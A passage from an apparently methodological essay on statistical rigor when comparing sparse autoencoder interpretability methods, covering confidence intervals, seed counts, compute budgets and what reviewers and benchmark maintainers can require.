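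There is still a case for tests, because readers have to decide which method to use and need a rule with known error rates. Tests and intervals also overlap in practice. For a simple comparison of means, a 95% interval that excludes zero is equivalent to $p<0.05$, and intervals also need a correction when there are many of them, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. It is therefore sensible to base the main claim on an interval and a margin chosen in advance, and to use p-values mainly to correct for multiple comparisons among the secondary metrics.

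Agarwal and colleagues recommend computing the intervals with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples training runs within each task. The interval applies only to the tested tasks, like the first row of the results table. They warn that it is too narrow with three runs. One reason is that resampling $n$ runs multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, which makes it 18% too small for three runs and 11% too small for five. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also makes the bootstrap the default, but recommends t-intervals where the scores are close enough to normal, because the bootstrap needs more data.

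Agarwal and colleagues also prefer the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, because a few extreme tasks can't dominate it. It is less suitable for comparing interpretability methods on a few models because it can discard losses that an auditor would want to know about. Applied to the 30 differences above, it would discard all five of B's losses.

### What one seed, three seeds and a full design support

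The main objection to this procedure is the GPU time and money it requires. At three hours per SAE, the rate for Chanin's Matryoshka SAEs, training the 60 SAEs in the worked example would take 180 hours on one GPU, and the pilot would take 15. Scoring on sae-probes and SCR would add roughly 40 hours. The autointerpretability scores would cost about $90 in judging-model fees, if they cost the same as Chanin's. Tuning would add to these figures, and longer training or larger language models could multiply them.

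Many researchers can't afford that, and it would be a mistake to stop them from publishing smaller studies. A better standard is to let the claim grow with the evidence. The early layer of model Q shows how the number of seeds changes what an author can say:

| Training runs per recipe | Result for Q's early layer | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.5 points | This B SAE scores higher than this A SAE |
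| Three | 1.0 points (−0.8 to 2.8) | B may be better on this layer, but the data are inconclusive |
| Five | 0.9 points (0.2 to 1.6) | B is better on this layer, by an uncertain amount |
| Five on each of six layers | 0.9 points (0.7 to 1.1), averaged over all six | B is better on average on the tested models |

A comparison using one seed can support a claim about the two SAEs that were trained, provided the gap between them exceeds evaluation noise. On sae-probes, where the minimum reliable difference was 0.4 points, a gap of 1.5 points exceeds it. But another seed on the same layer gave a gap of only 0.2 points, so the result can't support a claim about the training recipes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from one seed "an anecdote", which is fair when the claim is about recipes.

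Three seeds can be enough to show that a large effect exists, but not to estimate its size precisely. In the small language models trained for *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), halving a setting that controls the model's depth improved the loss by 0.353 bits per byte, about nine times the standard deviation between seeds. The 95% interval still ran from 0.179 to 0.528. The study reused the same seeds in several configurations, so it treated each seed as one block of related results, which left only about two degrees of freedom.

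A full design supports a claim about a recipe on the tested models, but even the worked example has too few models to support a claim about untested models.

Authors can publish at any of these levels if the title and abstract claim only what the data support. For example, "A new SAE design with promising results on one model" is an honest summary of a one-seed study.

### Where to spend a fixed budget

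The best use of extra computing time depends on the claim. Suppose a researcher can train at most 60 SAEs, and the variances are those estimated in the worked example. The table shows how precisely different designs would estimate B's average advantage across language models in general.

| Language models | Seed pairs per model | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | ±2.1 points |
| 5 | 6 | ±1.1 points |
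| 15 | 2 | ±0.5 points |

With the same number of SAEs, using fifteen models instead of three makes the interval about a quarter as wide. The figures are rough because three models give a poor estimate of the variation between models. Setting up each new model also takes work. For a claim about one model, the researcher should use the whole budget on seeds for that model.

Someone who only wants to compare recipes could score just the final checkpoints and use the time saved to train more SAEs. Chanin's two sets of SAEs took about 84 hours to train, but scoring their checkpoints took 500 to 650 hours. Chanin needed those scores to study how the metrics change during training.

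Varying more than the initial weights between training runs also helps. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the data sample caused more variation in results than any other source they measured, while the initial weights usually caused less than half as much. A hundred runs that differed only in their initial weights were equivalent to at most two fully independent repetitions. When the data sample and all the other random choices changed too, a hundred runs were equivalent to between 2 and 100, depending on the task, with no additional compute.

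Those hundred runs all used settings from a single tuning search and took 21 hours. Repeating the search for every run took 1,070 hours. Tuning once is therefore reasonable, but the author should disclose it, because the interval then leaves out the variation between tuning searches.

### What reviewers and benchmark maintainers can require

Reviewers often respond to a weak comparison by asking for more experiments. Asking for a narrower claim costs nothing and is often enough. A reviewer can reasonably expect a paper to state:

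- whether the claim concerns trained SAEs, recipes on the tested models or recipes on new models;
- the primary metric, the smallest difference that matters, and when the authors chose them;
- the number of training runs, what changed between them, and how many runs failed;
- how many settings and variants the authors tried for each method;
- the sparsity or circuit size at which they compared the methods;
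- the difference with an interval, and the unit that the interval treats as independent;
- the score of a null baseline;
- every individual score, in a file that others can reanalyse.

For autointerpretability, van der Ben and colleagues say that papers should also report the corpus, how the texts were selected, the number of draws, the explaining model and at least one measure of stability. Their list leaves out the judging model and the prompts, which papers should report too.

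More general checklists cover some of the same points. REFORMS, a 2024 checklist for research that uses machine learning, has 32 questions on topics such as data leakage, uncertainty and how far the findings generalise. CONSORT 2025 includes a diagram showing how many patients entered the trial, dropped out and were analysed. A similar count of SAEs trained, collapsed and excluded would show whether one recipe lost more runs than the other. Neither checklist covers matters specific to interpretability, such as matched sparsity or scores on random networks.

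If benchmark maintainers release copies of each baseline SAE trained with different seeds, other researchers can estimate how much scores vary between seeds without retraining the baselines. Maintainers can also publish repeated scores for a reference SAE, so that users can check their installation, and for a random SAE, so that users can see the floor of each metric.

Settings that look minor should stay fixed. In Chanin's synthetic tests, raising the batch size for training SCR's probes from 16 to 64 lowered SCR's correlation with true quality from 0.79 to 0.54. The software version matters too, because SAEBench's RAVEL code crashed with a newer release of a library it depends on.

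Leaderboard maintainers can follow Bouthillier and colleagues' advice to highlight every method that can't be distinguished statistically from the best one, instead of only the one with the highest score.
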